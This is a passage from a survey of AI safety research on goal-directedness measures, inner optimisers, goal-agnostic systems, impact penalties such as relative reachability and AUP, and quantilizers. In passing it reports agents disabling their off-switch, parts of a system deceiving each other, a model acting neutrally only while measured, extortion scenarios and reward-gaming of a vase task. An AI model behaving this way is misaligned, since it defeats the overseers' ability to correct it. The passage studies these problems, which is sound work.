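The adaptation test gives a yes or a no, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG compares a prediction based on a goal with a purely random guess.

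In the known-goal version, the inspector supplies a utility function. For every level of success that is possible on it, the method constructs the most random behaviour that reaches exactly that level. This gives a family of models that ranges from the hopeless to the expert, so a clumsy agent can still count as having a goal. The method then selects the member that best predicts the system. For a single decision with n options:

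MEG = average of [log q(action) − log(1/n)]

Here q(action) is the probability of the system's action under the best model, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. For several decisions, the terms are summed.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards it 80% of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 using natural logarithms. A coin toss scores −0.69. The difference is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese and zero for one that moves at random. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that this difference stays the same if we multiply all the utilities by ten, and that it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

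A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This fits the purpose of the measure, which is to assess how likely it is that the result was an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say such a mouse could be given a negative score, but they leave the measure without a sign for simplicity. The score therefore shows how strongly the behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

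In the unknown-goal version, the inspector names the variables a system might care about, and the method takes the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it or be indifferent. A theorem about this version shows that if a system can affect a distant result only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer result is at least as high as its score for the distant one. The inspector therefore does not have to follow events indefinitely, because an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow.

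MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge, and with probability 0.3 a wind carries it an extra square upward. In the first experiment, they mixed random actions into a good policy, in proportions from 10% to 90%. Both scores fell as the behaviour became more random. In the second, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each size. The known-goal score fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the policy is aiming at it. The unknown-goal score stayed high, because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks like the policy of an agent whose only goal is those squares. The method correctly detected that the policy was aiming at something, but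 the goal that fitted best was narrower than the real one.

These experiments were small, and computing the score may be impractical for large systems. Also, when the possible goals form a rich class, such as all those a neural network can represent, the search may miss the goal that fits best and so give only a lower bound on the true score. This is a particular problem for exclusion, because a lower bound can show that a system is goal-directed, but showing that it isn't requires an upper bound.

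### Finding a goal in any behaviour

A familiar objection to this line of work is that almost any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, so a theorem that excludes optimisers would exclude almost everything. For example, a machine that prints 7, then 2, then 9 is a perfect optimiser under a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that printout and 0 to every other.

*Defining optimization* says that this is not a serious threat but that a good definition has to resolve it. One way is to require adaptation, as Kenton and colleagues do. The machine would presumably go on printing 7, 2, 9 even if the printout began to have different effects, so it would fail this test. MacDermott and colleagues instead leave the system's own actions out of the list of variables. They admit that otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model against the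 text it produces would tell us little. A third option is to penalise complicated utility functions.

These remedies probably work, but their results depend heavily on which variables are listed. A system strongly directed at something nobody thought to include may get a misleadingly low score, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. An inspector who cannot include everything will naturally include what people would mind losing control of, such as money, weapons and their own opinions. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that somebody suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. The unknown-goal version suits this case well, but only because somebody already thought users' preferences worth watching. Nobody has to say which preferences would be good, so this requires much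 less than a full value specification, but it still requires information about what matters to people.

Even a high score may not identify the goal, because the measure depends on how the system behaves in the situations observed. As with Barnett's lander, two goals can predict the behaviour equally well until a new situation arises in which their predictions differ. MacDermott and colleagues suggest two possible improvements: changing the environment to see which goals still predict the behaviour, as Kenton and colleagues do, or examining the system's internal workings directly. They consider the second promising but at an early stage.

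### Definitions since 2025

More recent work has not produced an agreed definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency". This definition requires, among other things, that a system can generate actions towards a given objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes. It spells out the adaptation test in terms of abilities but gives no new way to detect them.

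*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes an ideal agent and measures how far other systems are from it. The ideal combines curiosity, which concerns errors in the agent's predictions, with empowerment, the amount of information the agent's actions carry about what its sensors will later register. A part of a system close to the ideal would count as an inner optimiser. Kapelko checks the idea against six familiar instrumental goals, including self-preservation and gathering resources, and finds that each fits curiosity, empowerment or both.

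The inspector does not have to supply a goal, but there is little reason yet to trust the measure. Kapelko concedes that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds" and does not apply it to a trained system. Kapelko also writes that agents maximise empowerment, but the printed formula has them minimise a sum that includes it, so the empowerment term would need a negative weight. The measure might also miss an inner optimiser with a narrow aim and little curiosity, because it could be far from the ideal, yet this could be just the kind of optimiser an inspector is looking for.

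### Parts that work against the whole

Even with a perfect detector, inspectors would have to decide which optimisers to allow. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under the name subsystem alignment, the problem of building an agent whose parts do not work against each other or pursue goals nobody intended.

A system that builds houses might give the stairs to a specialised part of itself. If that part's only goal is to build stairs, it has no reason to leave room for bedrooms. It should build stairs that suit the house, but if it had the entire goal of building a good house, the work would no longer be divided. The system could instead give it the goal of satisfying the other parts, but it may then find it easier to convince them that the stairs are good than to build good stairs. Deception could also arise if one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge its own success.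 The second may learn to deceive the first once it becomes much more capable than the first.

Here "unwanted" is judged by the goal of the whole system, so the standard need not refer to human values. A house-building system whose parts all serve its goal could still build on top of somebody's home. Demski and Garrabrant think that aligning the parts may not be very hard when people design them. But nobody can design every part of a system that solves new problems. The designers have to search a large space of programs and keep whatever works, and a search for a program that makes pizza may find one whose goal is to knead dough. That goal is simpler than making pizza and produces the same results in every case the search checked. More checking is a poor remedy on its own because, in the worst case, the number of trials needed to trust a program grows with its length faster than any computable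 function.

A simple solution would be to allow no optimisers among the parts. The house-builder would search a list of staircase designs without creating anything that has goals about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant object that a powerful search will still tend to produce agents, because agents are good at getting results. They also ask how anyone can find an unknown solution without trying things. A literal ban on everything Flint calls an optimising system would rule out his square-root program and a building crew. It would still allow some useful AI, such as a network that recognises faces in photographs, which Flint says is not an optimising system. But the main reason for wanting a very capable system is to do things nobody knows how to do, such as copying a strawberry cell by cell, and it is hard to see how a system could do that without searching.

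The practical aim is therefore to exclude optimisers "beyond what was intended", so the inspector needs a description of what the designers intended. An assigned goal may be enough if someone can state it exactly. If the designers could convey the goal only through examples, the inspector has no definite description to compare the parts with.

### Checking the search and the goal separately

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes keeping the search but dividing the model into an optimisation procedure, which should be value-neutral, and an objective, which is value-laden. Inspectors would separately verify that the procedure is neutral and that the objective has the right properties. An example of a neutral procedure is "Predict which action will produce the most value, and take it", because it can be combined with any objective.

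By neutral, Hubinger means that the procedure does not favour some objectives over others. To measure this, take a set of objectives and let the procedure work for each in turn. Record how much better each one does than if the system had done nothing, and calculate the standard deviation of these gains, which is a measure of how widely they spread. In this invented example, two procedures provide the same average benefit:

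| Objective | Gain from procedure A | Gain from procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| More clicks | 5 | 9 |
| More sales | 5 | 5 |
| Happier users | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.3 |

Procedure A is neutral between the three. Procedure B is much better at raising clicks than at making people happy, perhaps because clicks are easier to count. Hubinger worries about procedures like B even when the system is trying to do what people want, because the values that are easy to specify would gradually win out over the rest.

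This use of "value-neutral" is more precise than most, but it still requires information about values. Somebody has to choose the set of objectives. In Hubinger's version the set contains everything people care about, and he lists removing this requirement as future work. Somebody also has to put the gains on a common scale. Clicks and happiness share no natural unit, and a different scale could make procedure B look neutral. The objective itself also needs checking. Hubinger suggests verifying that it is corrigible, which would mean specifying deference rather than values.

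One reader pointed out that if the set includes both paperclips and perpetual motion machines, every procedure will look biased, since nothing can produce a perpetual motion machine. The reader thought normalising the gains might help but was not sure how to do it. Another feared that a deceptive model would behave neutrally only while someone was measuring it. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the model's internal algorithm, not its output, but agreed that such deception remains possible unless inspectors can also guarantee that the model does not plan beyond its immediate task. A third reader doubted that anyone could cleanly separate optimisation from objectives. This last doubt matters because the plan requires that separation, and Hubinger offers the formula only as a starting point.

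### Systems without goals about the world

A further proposal is to build systems that have no goals about the outside world. *FAQ* calls such systems goal agnostic and defines them by two conditions. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. Second, the system must not be describable as having unconditional preferences about the world. Any utility function it has concerns only which output goes with which input.

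The second condition is not enough without the first. For example, a machine might have a switch that selects either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcome. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch. The *FAQ* accepts that goal-agnostic systems are not "intrinsically and necessarily safe", and says that anyone who flips the switch to DevilBot may be unable to flip it back.

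The main candidates are language models that predict text. The text so far acts as the switch, but it has an enormous number of positions. The *FAQ* suggests imagining 10⁵⁰⁰, one of which is DevilBot. Such a model could beat a human at chess by predicting the moves of a superb player. It would have no tendency to do anything else to avoid losing, whereas an unlimited optimiser whose only aim was not to lose might do terrible things to make sure of it. Provided that training never acted directly on its internal representations, the model would also have no motive to hide its workings from inspectors, which would make the other kinds of inspection easier.

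The probability in the first condition applies to random samples, but people do not choose their requests at random. Users look for positions that get things done, so they may reach a dangerous one even if only one position in 10⁵⁰⁰ is dangerous. The *FAQ* acknowledges that its definition sets no minimum for how hard it must be to reach a dangerous position. A system that wants nothing also has no reason of its own to check whether its output will cause a disaster. The *FAQ* estimates a chance of about 70% that there are roughly goal-agnostic designs from which people could usefully draw strongly superhuman abilities, but this is a considered guess rather than a proven result.

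This proposal uses a lot of information about what people want. The *FAQ* advises users to make requests in ordinary language and let the model fill in what they leave unsaid, instead of writing down a target for an optimiser. The model can do this because it has learned from human writing how people live and what they usually mean. Nobody has to write a utility function, but the system still depends on a learned model of human wants and on the user's request.

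### Dangerous answers from a system that is not an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that even successfully excluding agents would not remove the danger. The essay imagines a text predictor with better intuition than any human but no wants or memory. For each answer, it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would ask the predictor for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

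The model produced this program because it is good at finding effective answers, not because it wants paperclips or plans to become an agent. If the owner ran the program, it might crash, or it might place a dozen unwanted orders. The author worries about a case in which some of the copies detect that they are badly coordinated and write better programs to organise the rest, until a swarm of programs is skilfully pursuing paperclips. In the story, the owner reads the code and decides not to run it.

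The essay then considers some obvious restrictions. A model forbidden to call itself can recommend calling a different one. A model allowed only to advise on building a paperclip factory could help invent self-replicating machines, which somebody could turn into a weapon by sending them the wrong instructions. A model confined to improving ordinary technology may speed up computers so much that someone else builds a dangerous AI. The author concludes that the danger lies in being extremely good at general tasks, because this brings dangerous options within reach, and that agents only make those options harder to avoid.

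This is a story, not an experiment, and it relies on several large jumps, especially from a crude loop of programs to a well-organised swarm. But it gives good reason to doubt that a certificate for one component would cover a larger system. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the predictor with frozen settings might not be an agent, but the predictor and the looping program together probably would be, because the combination would try other ideas if buying paperclips online stopped working. A theorem about the predictor would still be true, but it would not apply to the combination.

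The essay and the *FAQ* disagree mainly about how easily someone could reach a dangerous answer. According to the *FAQ*, making a goal-agnostic system resist correction would take a series of bad decisions. In the paperclip story, it takes two ordinary questions and a willingness to run the code. Careful users could get a great deal of safe work out of a system without goals if the *FAQ* is right, but if the essay is right, inspectors would have to examine the answers as well as the machine, and they could not identify the dangerous ones without knowing what people want to avoid.

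## Limiting side effects without listing them

Even if inspectors cannot recognise every dangerous optimiser, designers might still limit how much a system changes outside its task. A list of forbidden harms would never be complete, but the category "any impact" includes every harm without naming one. According to Arbital, it may also be simpler to convey than "bad impact". Similarly, "every possible book" fully describes an enormous library, but describing a library that holds one particular book requires that book's text.

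The drawback is that a ban on any impact also covers the effects the system exists to produce. Arbital proposes telling the system to cure cancer with as few side effects as possible and to check the remaining ones with a human operator. People would then judge a short list of actual effects and would not have to foresee every possible harm. Other researchers have looked for an impact measure, a formula that penalises a system for changing the world, whatever its task. Most of their proposals have the same form:

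Total score = task score − weight × distance from the baseline

This formula doesn't mention human values, but somebody has to choose the baseline, the weight and a way of measuring distance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) names the baseline as one of the difficulties.

### Comparing the world with and without the system

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), an early formal proposal, gives the system the utility function U = u − μR, where u scores performance on the task, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the impact penalty. The paper caps u so that no gain on the task can compensate for an enormous penalty.

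The proposal's baseline is the world in which the system never gets switched on. To give that world a definite probability, the starting signal is sent along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system compares the future it predicts if the signal arrives (X) with the one it predicts if the gas blocks the signal (¬X).

A comparison atom by atom would be useless, because every action eventually moves every atom. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world using millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and one version of the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

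R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

Nobody needs to care about these variables. The hope is that a system cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. Using probabilities also means that accidents add little to the penalty. Suppose the system serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a close election. The system could not have predicted this, so the probabilities hardly differ.

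This version of R can penalise a catastrophe less than a harmless change. Suppose that without the system the world would end up in one of 1,000 cells, all equally likely. The system kills everyone and leaves the world in one of 1,000 other cells, also equally likely. No cell's probability has changed by more than 0.001. A harmless system that raised the probability of one ordinary cell from 0.001 to 0.003 would get twice the penalty. Adding up the changes over all the cells would correct this, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work.

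They also consider a penalty based on a large set of utility functions. The system has a high impact if knowing that it was switched on would greatly change the expected value of any of them. They suggest that an AI could choose a set likely to include more or less everything people care about, and that designers could add many other functions as a precaution. This applies Arbital's argument to values themselves, since nobody has to identify the right function, although the set has to contain something close to it.

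A system with no impact would be useless, and Armstrong and Levinstein admit that they really want low negative impact. They therefore make an exception for a benefit that people can describe exactly. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and two systems, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each must keep its impact low on the assumption that the other is switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so providing a correct coordinate would change almost nothing. With both coordinates, people can deflect the asteroid. The method fails if the systems can move about and detect each other. Someone must also specify the wanted effect, though not the unwanted ones.

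### Counting the states that stay within reach

Many of the side effects people worry about are hard to undo. An obvious penalty would therefore apply whenever an agent could no longer return to its starting state, but it would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

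Relative reachability = average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

Here c is the current state and b is the baseline state. In the simplest version, reach(x, y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version lowers the value for every step needed to get from x to y, so a vase that takes a long time to mend also counts as a loss.

Consider a robot in a grid of two rows and three columns. It starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A vase stands between them, and the robot breaks it if it enters that square. While the vase is intact the robot can be in any of the other five squares, and once it is broken the robot can be in any of the six, which makes 11 states in all. Before the breakage all 11 are within reach, but afterwards only six are. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45. Let the goal be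 worth 10 points and each move cost one, compare each move with standing still, and set the weight at 10:

| Route | Moves | Score before penalty | Relative reachability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| Along the bottom row | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The robot goes round the vase, although nobody told it that vases matter. It does this at any weight above 4.4, but at a weight of 4 it would walk through the vase.

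Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on learning agents in similar small grids, with 10,000 practice episodes per run and 20 runs per design. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. The agent with no penalty took the short route. So did the agent penalised for being unable to return to its starting state, because both routes left it on the far side of the box, where it could not restore the original arrangement. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

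### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures side effects in terms of goals rather than states. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers will often give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken factory equipment. The agent should therefore stay able to do well at the correct goal without knowing what it is. Protecting its ability to pursue many other goals may achieve this, because a single side effect can hinder many goals, as spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor.

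The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect on the i-th function after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task's reward, λ is the weight, and Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

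Surprisingly, the auxiliary functions can be random. The vase grid helps to explain why none of them has to be about vases. Suppose each of the 11 states has a random reward between 0 and 1 and, ignoring travel time, a function's value is the highest reward still within reach. Breaking the vase lowers this value whenever the best of the 11 states is one of the five with an intact vase. The chance of this is 5/11, or about 45%, for one random function. With five functions, the chance that breaking the vase lowers the value of at least one is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or about 95%.

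Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. They used 30 random functions by default but found that five functions were enough. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, rescuing a vase only to put it back in danger, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests. The full version of AUP passed all five, but it had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model disabled the off-switch.

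AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains may also make it harder for the agent to make improvements that people would welcome.

The theorems in the 2019 paper show that the learning process settles on a stable answer and that rescaling the rewards makes no essential difference, but they put no limit on side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) comes closer to the kind of guarantee that agent foundations researchers hope for. It proves that an agent that can still return to its starting state has lost only a limited amount of value on the true goal, whatever that goal is.

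An agent that can return to its starting state in ten steps could do so and then act as well as it could have at the start. If rewards are never negative and each step of delay multiplies them by 0.99, the agent therefore keeps at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the original value. Nobody has to specify the goal, but it must be one that the agent's description of the world can express. The guarantee also doesn't account for anything terrible that happens before the agent returns. Turner and colleagues note that in many environments the agent has no way back, and the guarantee doesn't apply there.

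### Tests in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test for these methods and warned that they needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably. An agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but its reward does not depend on the green cells it may destroy in the process.

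For the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used just one auxiliary reward function. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and then trained on the task with the AUP penalty. On most tasks the whole process took five million steps. The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task alone. Side effects were measured by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The results were averages, generally over four sets of eight game levels with five runs on each set:

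| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and improved task performance on two of them. These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they are uneven, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels used for training. Agents given a cruder penalty for any change from the starting state disturbed the green cells less than AUP agents did on two of the three tasks without random new cells, but they earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

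The auxiliary reward came from random exploration, but it wasn't entirely random, because the network behind it had learned some of the game's structure. When Turner and colleagues skipped the network and used a random combination of what was on the screen, the agent still cut side effects by 48% on the task with random new cells, but improved little on the others. They suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so almost any one goal can stand in for the rest. This may be true in SafeLife but not in a hospital or an economy.

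The main tests date from 2018 to 2020 and used small agents in games. Turner returned to the method in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to supervising AI agents and proves a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. However, people have to specify what counts as a bad outcome and which action is the safe default.

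### What would have happened anyway

A poorly chosen baseline can make an agent do things it would otherwise have no reason to do. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent whose baseline was the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because losing the sushi counted as a side effect no matter who caused it.

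Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. In the tests, some agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed.

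AUP avoids this by resetting the baseline at every step, so once the vase is safe, the new baseline includes a safe vase. Krakovna and colleagues also adopted this stepwise baseline, but Krakovna later came to think it was a mistake. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it before the wind or a burglar gets in, even though people would want it to undo what it did.

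A designer therefore needs a baseline that makes the agent close the door but not return the vase to the belt, because saving the vase was the point of the task, while opening the door was only a means to the shopping. Similarly, a cancer cure lets patients live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and an agent that cancelled those effects would defeat the purpose of the cure. Krakovna thought that distinguishing such effects from side effects might require some information about human preferences. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest using a causal diagram instead, to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal and let the agent undo the rest. That would need less information about values, but it works only for tasks with a definite goal state, and they describe the general problem as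 unsolved.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless either. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if this crash is the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. Designers can replace inaction with something like "stay in the lane" as the baseline, but they choose that policy because they already consider it safe.

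Using inaction as the baseline also assumes an answer to the moral question of whether an agent is responsible for harm it fails to prevent. By this measure, an agent that could stop an asteroid but doesn't has no impact. Many people would accept that for a machine they do not trust, but others would hold it responsible for the deaths.

### Choosing what to count and how heavily

In the vase grid, the penalty for breaking the vase depends heavily on how the designers describe the world. If they record only the robot's position, there are six states, all still reachable after the vase breaks, so the penalty is zero. If they also record which of four ways an intact vase is facing, and the robot can turn it, there are 20 intact states and six broken ones. The penalty for the same breakage rises from 0.45 to 20/26, or 0.77. A designer who thinks vases are important will probably describe them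 in more detail, and so give them more weight without writing down any values.

Even a detailed description may leave out what makes a difference good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste that is mostly toxic, while another produces more waste that is harmless, perhaps oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Increasing the penalty's weight only shuts down the plant. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. This would help here, but it is a form of value specification.

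Somebody also has to decide whose abilities matter. AUP measures what the agent could still achieve, not what people could. If a robot locks people in their rooms and can unlock the doors in a moment, its own abilities hardly change, but theirs change a great deal. If the measure protected people's abilities from any change instead, the robot could never help anyone do something new.

The overall weight is no easier to choose. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful. They warn that a designer might lower it a million times without effect, and that the next reduction might take the system straight from inaction to disaster. News that the system had done anything at all might also influence economic policy or later AI research, in which case no weight would allow useful work with low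 impact.

The experimental results depended on the penalty's weight, λ. In the 2019 grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else and incurred the full penalty. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with any λ above 1 the agent never finished. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each design and chose the best using a score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers actually wanted. This is a fair way to find out whether any weight works, but outside a test, a designer who had such a score could give it to the agent directly.

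Better prediction may make the choice even harder, because a system that foresaw how its breakfast would swing the election could no longer count the result as an accident. Lindner and colleagues add that making the system worse at prediction would not solve the problem, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them.

### Whether a measure can be neutral, safe and useful

Shah generalised from these difficulties during online discussions of Turner's early work on AUP. He believed that no impact measure could at once be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and let an AI system do useful things. He said that he had not proved this, and that his argument was not strong enough to oblige everyone to agree.

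Any two of the three properties (neutrality about values, safety and usefulness) are easy to get. Suppose that a task is worth at most 1 point and doing nothing is worth 0. A penalty of 2 for every action except doing nothing is neutral and prevents the system from causing a catastrophe, but it also prevents the system from doing anything else. A penalty of zero is neutral and allows useful work, but it doesn't prevent catastrophes. A complete and correct account of human values would be safe and useful, but not neutral.

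Shah's main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Its victory would have been a catastrophe if people had valued human superiority at games highly enough. They did not, so a useful measure should allow AlphaGo. Shah asked how a measure could do that without using some information about what people value.

Turner replied that a low-impact program could win at Go and leave people able to win again, for instance by switching it off. The loss would be permanent only for someone whose goal was never to lose, and he doubted that human goals are like this. He argued that real catastrophes, unlike harmless events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. Another participant suggested that never causing an instance of extreme suffering is a goal of this kind. An AI system might threaten people with such suffering to extort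 them, without changing much else in the world. Turner thought AUP would discourage this, because people would probably switch off a system that did it, and the system would count the loss of its abilities as an impact.

This reply led to a disagreement about what "independent of values" means. If people switch off systems that do things they hate, then a system that predicts its own shutdown is responding to their values. Shah thought that a measure that relied heavily on this effect was no longer neutral. Turner answered that the system didn't need to be given any information about values, only to predict what people would do. Both descriptions are accurate. The formula stays the same whatever people want, but its results depend on what they want and are safe only if people notice the problem and can act on it.

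Turner wanted an impact measure to be neutral because designers would rely on it mainly in case their attempt to teach the system human values had failed, and a measure that depended on the same teaching might fail too. He also asked critics to describe a terrible outcome that involves little impact by any neutral standard, and said he had not yet seen one. One reply questioned whether this was the right test. According to the reply, people want AI systems to help them through a period of rapid change, which is itself an enormous impact, and things may go wrong through a gradual loss of control rather than one dramatic act. It isn't obvious that the bad version of such a future involves more impact than the good one.

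Turner also objected that Shah had generalised too soon. He thought that an easy mistake, taking "I don't presently see how to do it" to mean "it can't be done", had held back earlier work on impact measures. Shah then restated his claim more cautiously, as a challenge that any new proposal should answer. Turner has since withdrawn his support for the list of requirements, including neutrality, that he had been using to grade impact measures.

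Krakovna, who had designed one of the leading measures, largely agreed with Shah. In the AXRP interview she said that a measure probably could not be both useful and independent of values, but she did not think this mattered very much. Designers could bring in preferences through the description of the world or the weights on different options. A separate impact penalty might still be easier to inspect than a single learned account of everything people want, though she was not certain it would be easier to build.

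Whether the conflict is real depends on whose values the measure has to be safe for. If it has to be safe for every imaginable set of values, the conflict can be proved. Suppose the measure allows some plan that makes a difference to the world. Somebody could hold values on which that difference is a catastrophe, so the measure must forbid every plan except doing nothing. This argument generalises the AlphaGo example and is correct, but it has little bearing on human beings, who hold only some of the imaginable sets of values.

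The claim is false in at least one small world if the measure only has to be safe for people who care about which states remain available, and not about what happens along the way. In the vase grid, a robot using relative reachability goes round the vase to its goal, and all 11 states are still reachable. The measure is neutral, the robot has done its job, and people with such values have lost nothing except a little time. The 2020 theorem about returning to the starting state extends this reasoning to any environment where a return is possible.

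Human values and the real world lie somewhere between these cases. People mind some things that leave no lasting trace, such as a year of pain, and almost everything a powerful system does is irreversible in some respect, down to its effects on the weather and the orbits of the planets. Shah's claim is therefore plausible for a capable system acting freely in the world, but nobody has established it. A proof would have to define a range of values that plausibly includes ours, a threshold for catastrophe and a list of useful tasks. It would then have to show that every measure calculated without information about values either forbids all the useful plans or allows a catastrophic one. To give a counterexample, someone would have to fix the measure's baseline, variables and weight before asking what people want. They would then have to prove that, in a world where nothing returns exactly to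 its starting state, the measure allows a useful task and keeps losses small for every set of values in the range.

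## Limiting how strongly a system optimises

An agent with an impact penalty still searches as hard as it can for the plan with the highest total score, so if the penalty formula contains a mistake, the search may well find a plan that exploits it. Some researchers would rather limit the search, letting a system pursue its stated goal, even a badly stated one, but only hard enough to do somewhat better than people usually do.

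Suppose a system has to make money on the stock market, and nobody has told it not to cause a crash. The most profitable trades that people commonly make are mostly just good trades, but if the system searches all possible trades, the most profitable one may wreck the market. A system that keeps to fairly ordinary actions can use its stated goal to choose well among them, and will seldom reach the actions for which that goal is a terrible guide.

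### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor developed this idea at MIRI in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the market crash as an example of what can go wrong with a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, needs a stated goal, a base distribution over actions and a fraction q. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to perform it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the goal and keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

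In this invented example, q is 0.1:

| Action | Base distribution | Expected profit | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a little of everything | 70% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Back a few fashionable firms | 20% | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Find an undervalued firm | 9.9% | 12 | 99% | 0% |
| Cause a crash and profit from it | 0.1% | 500 | 1% | 100% |

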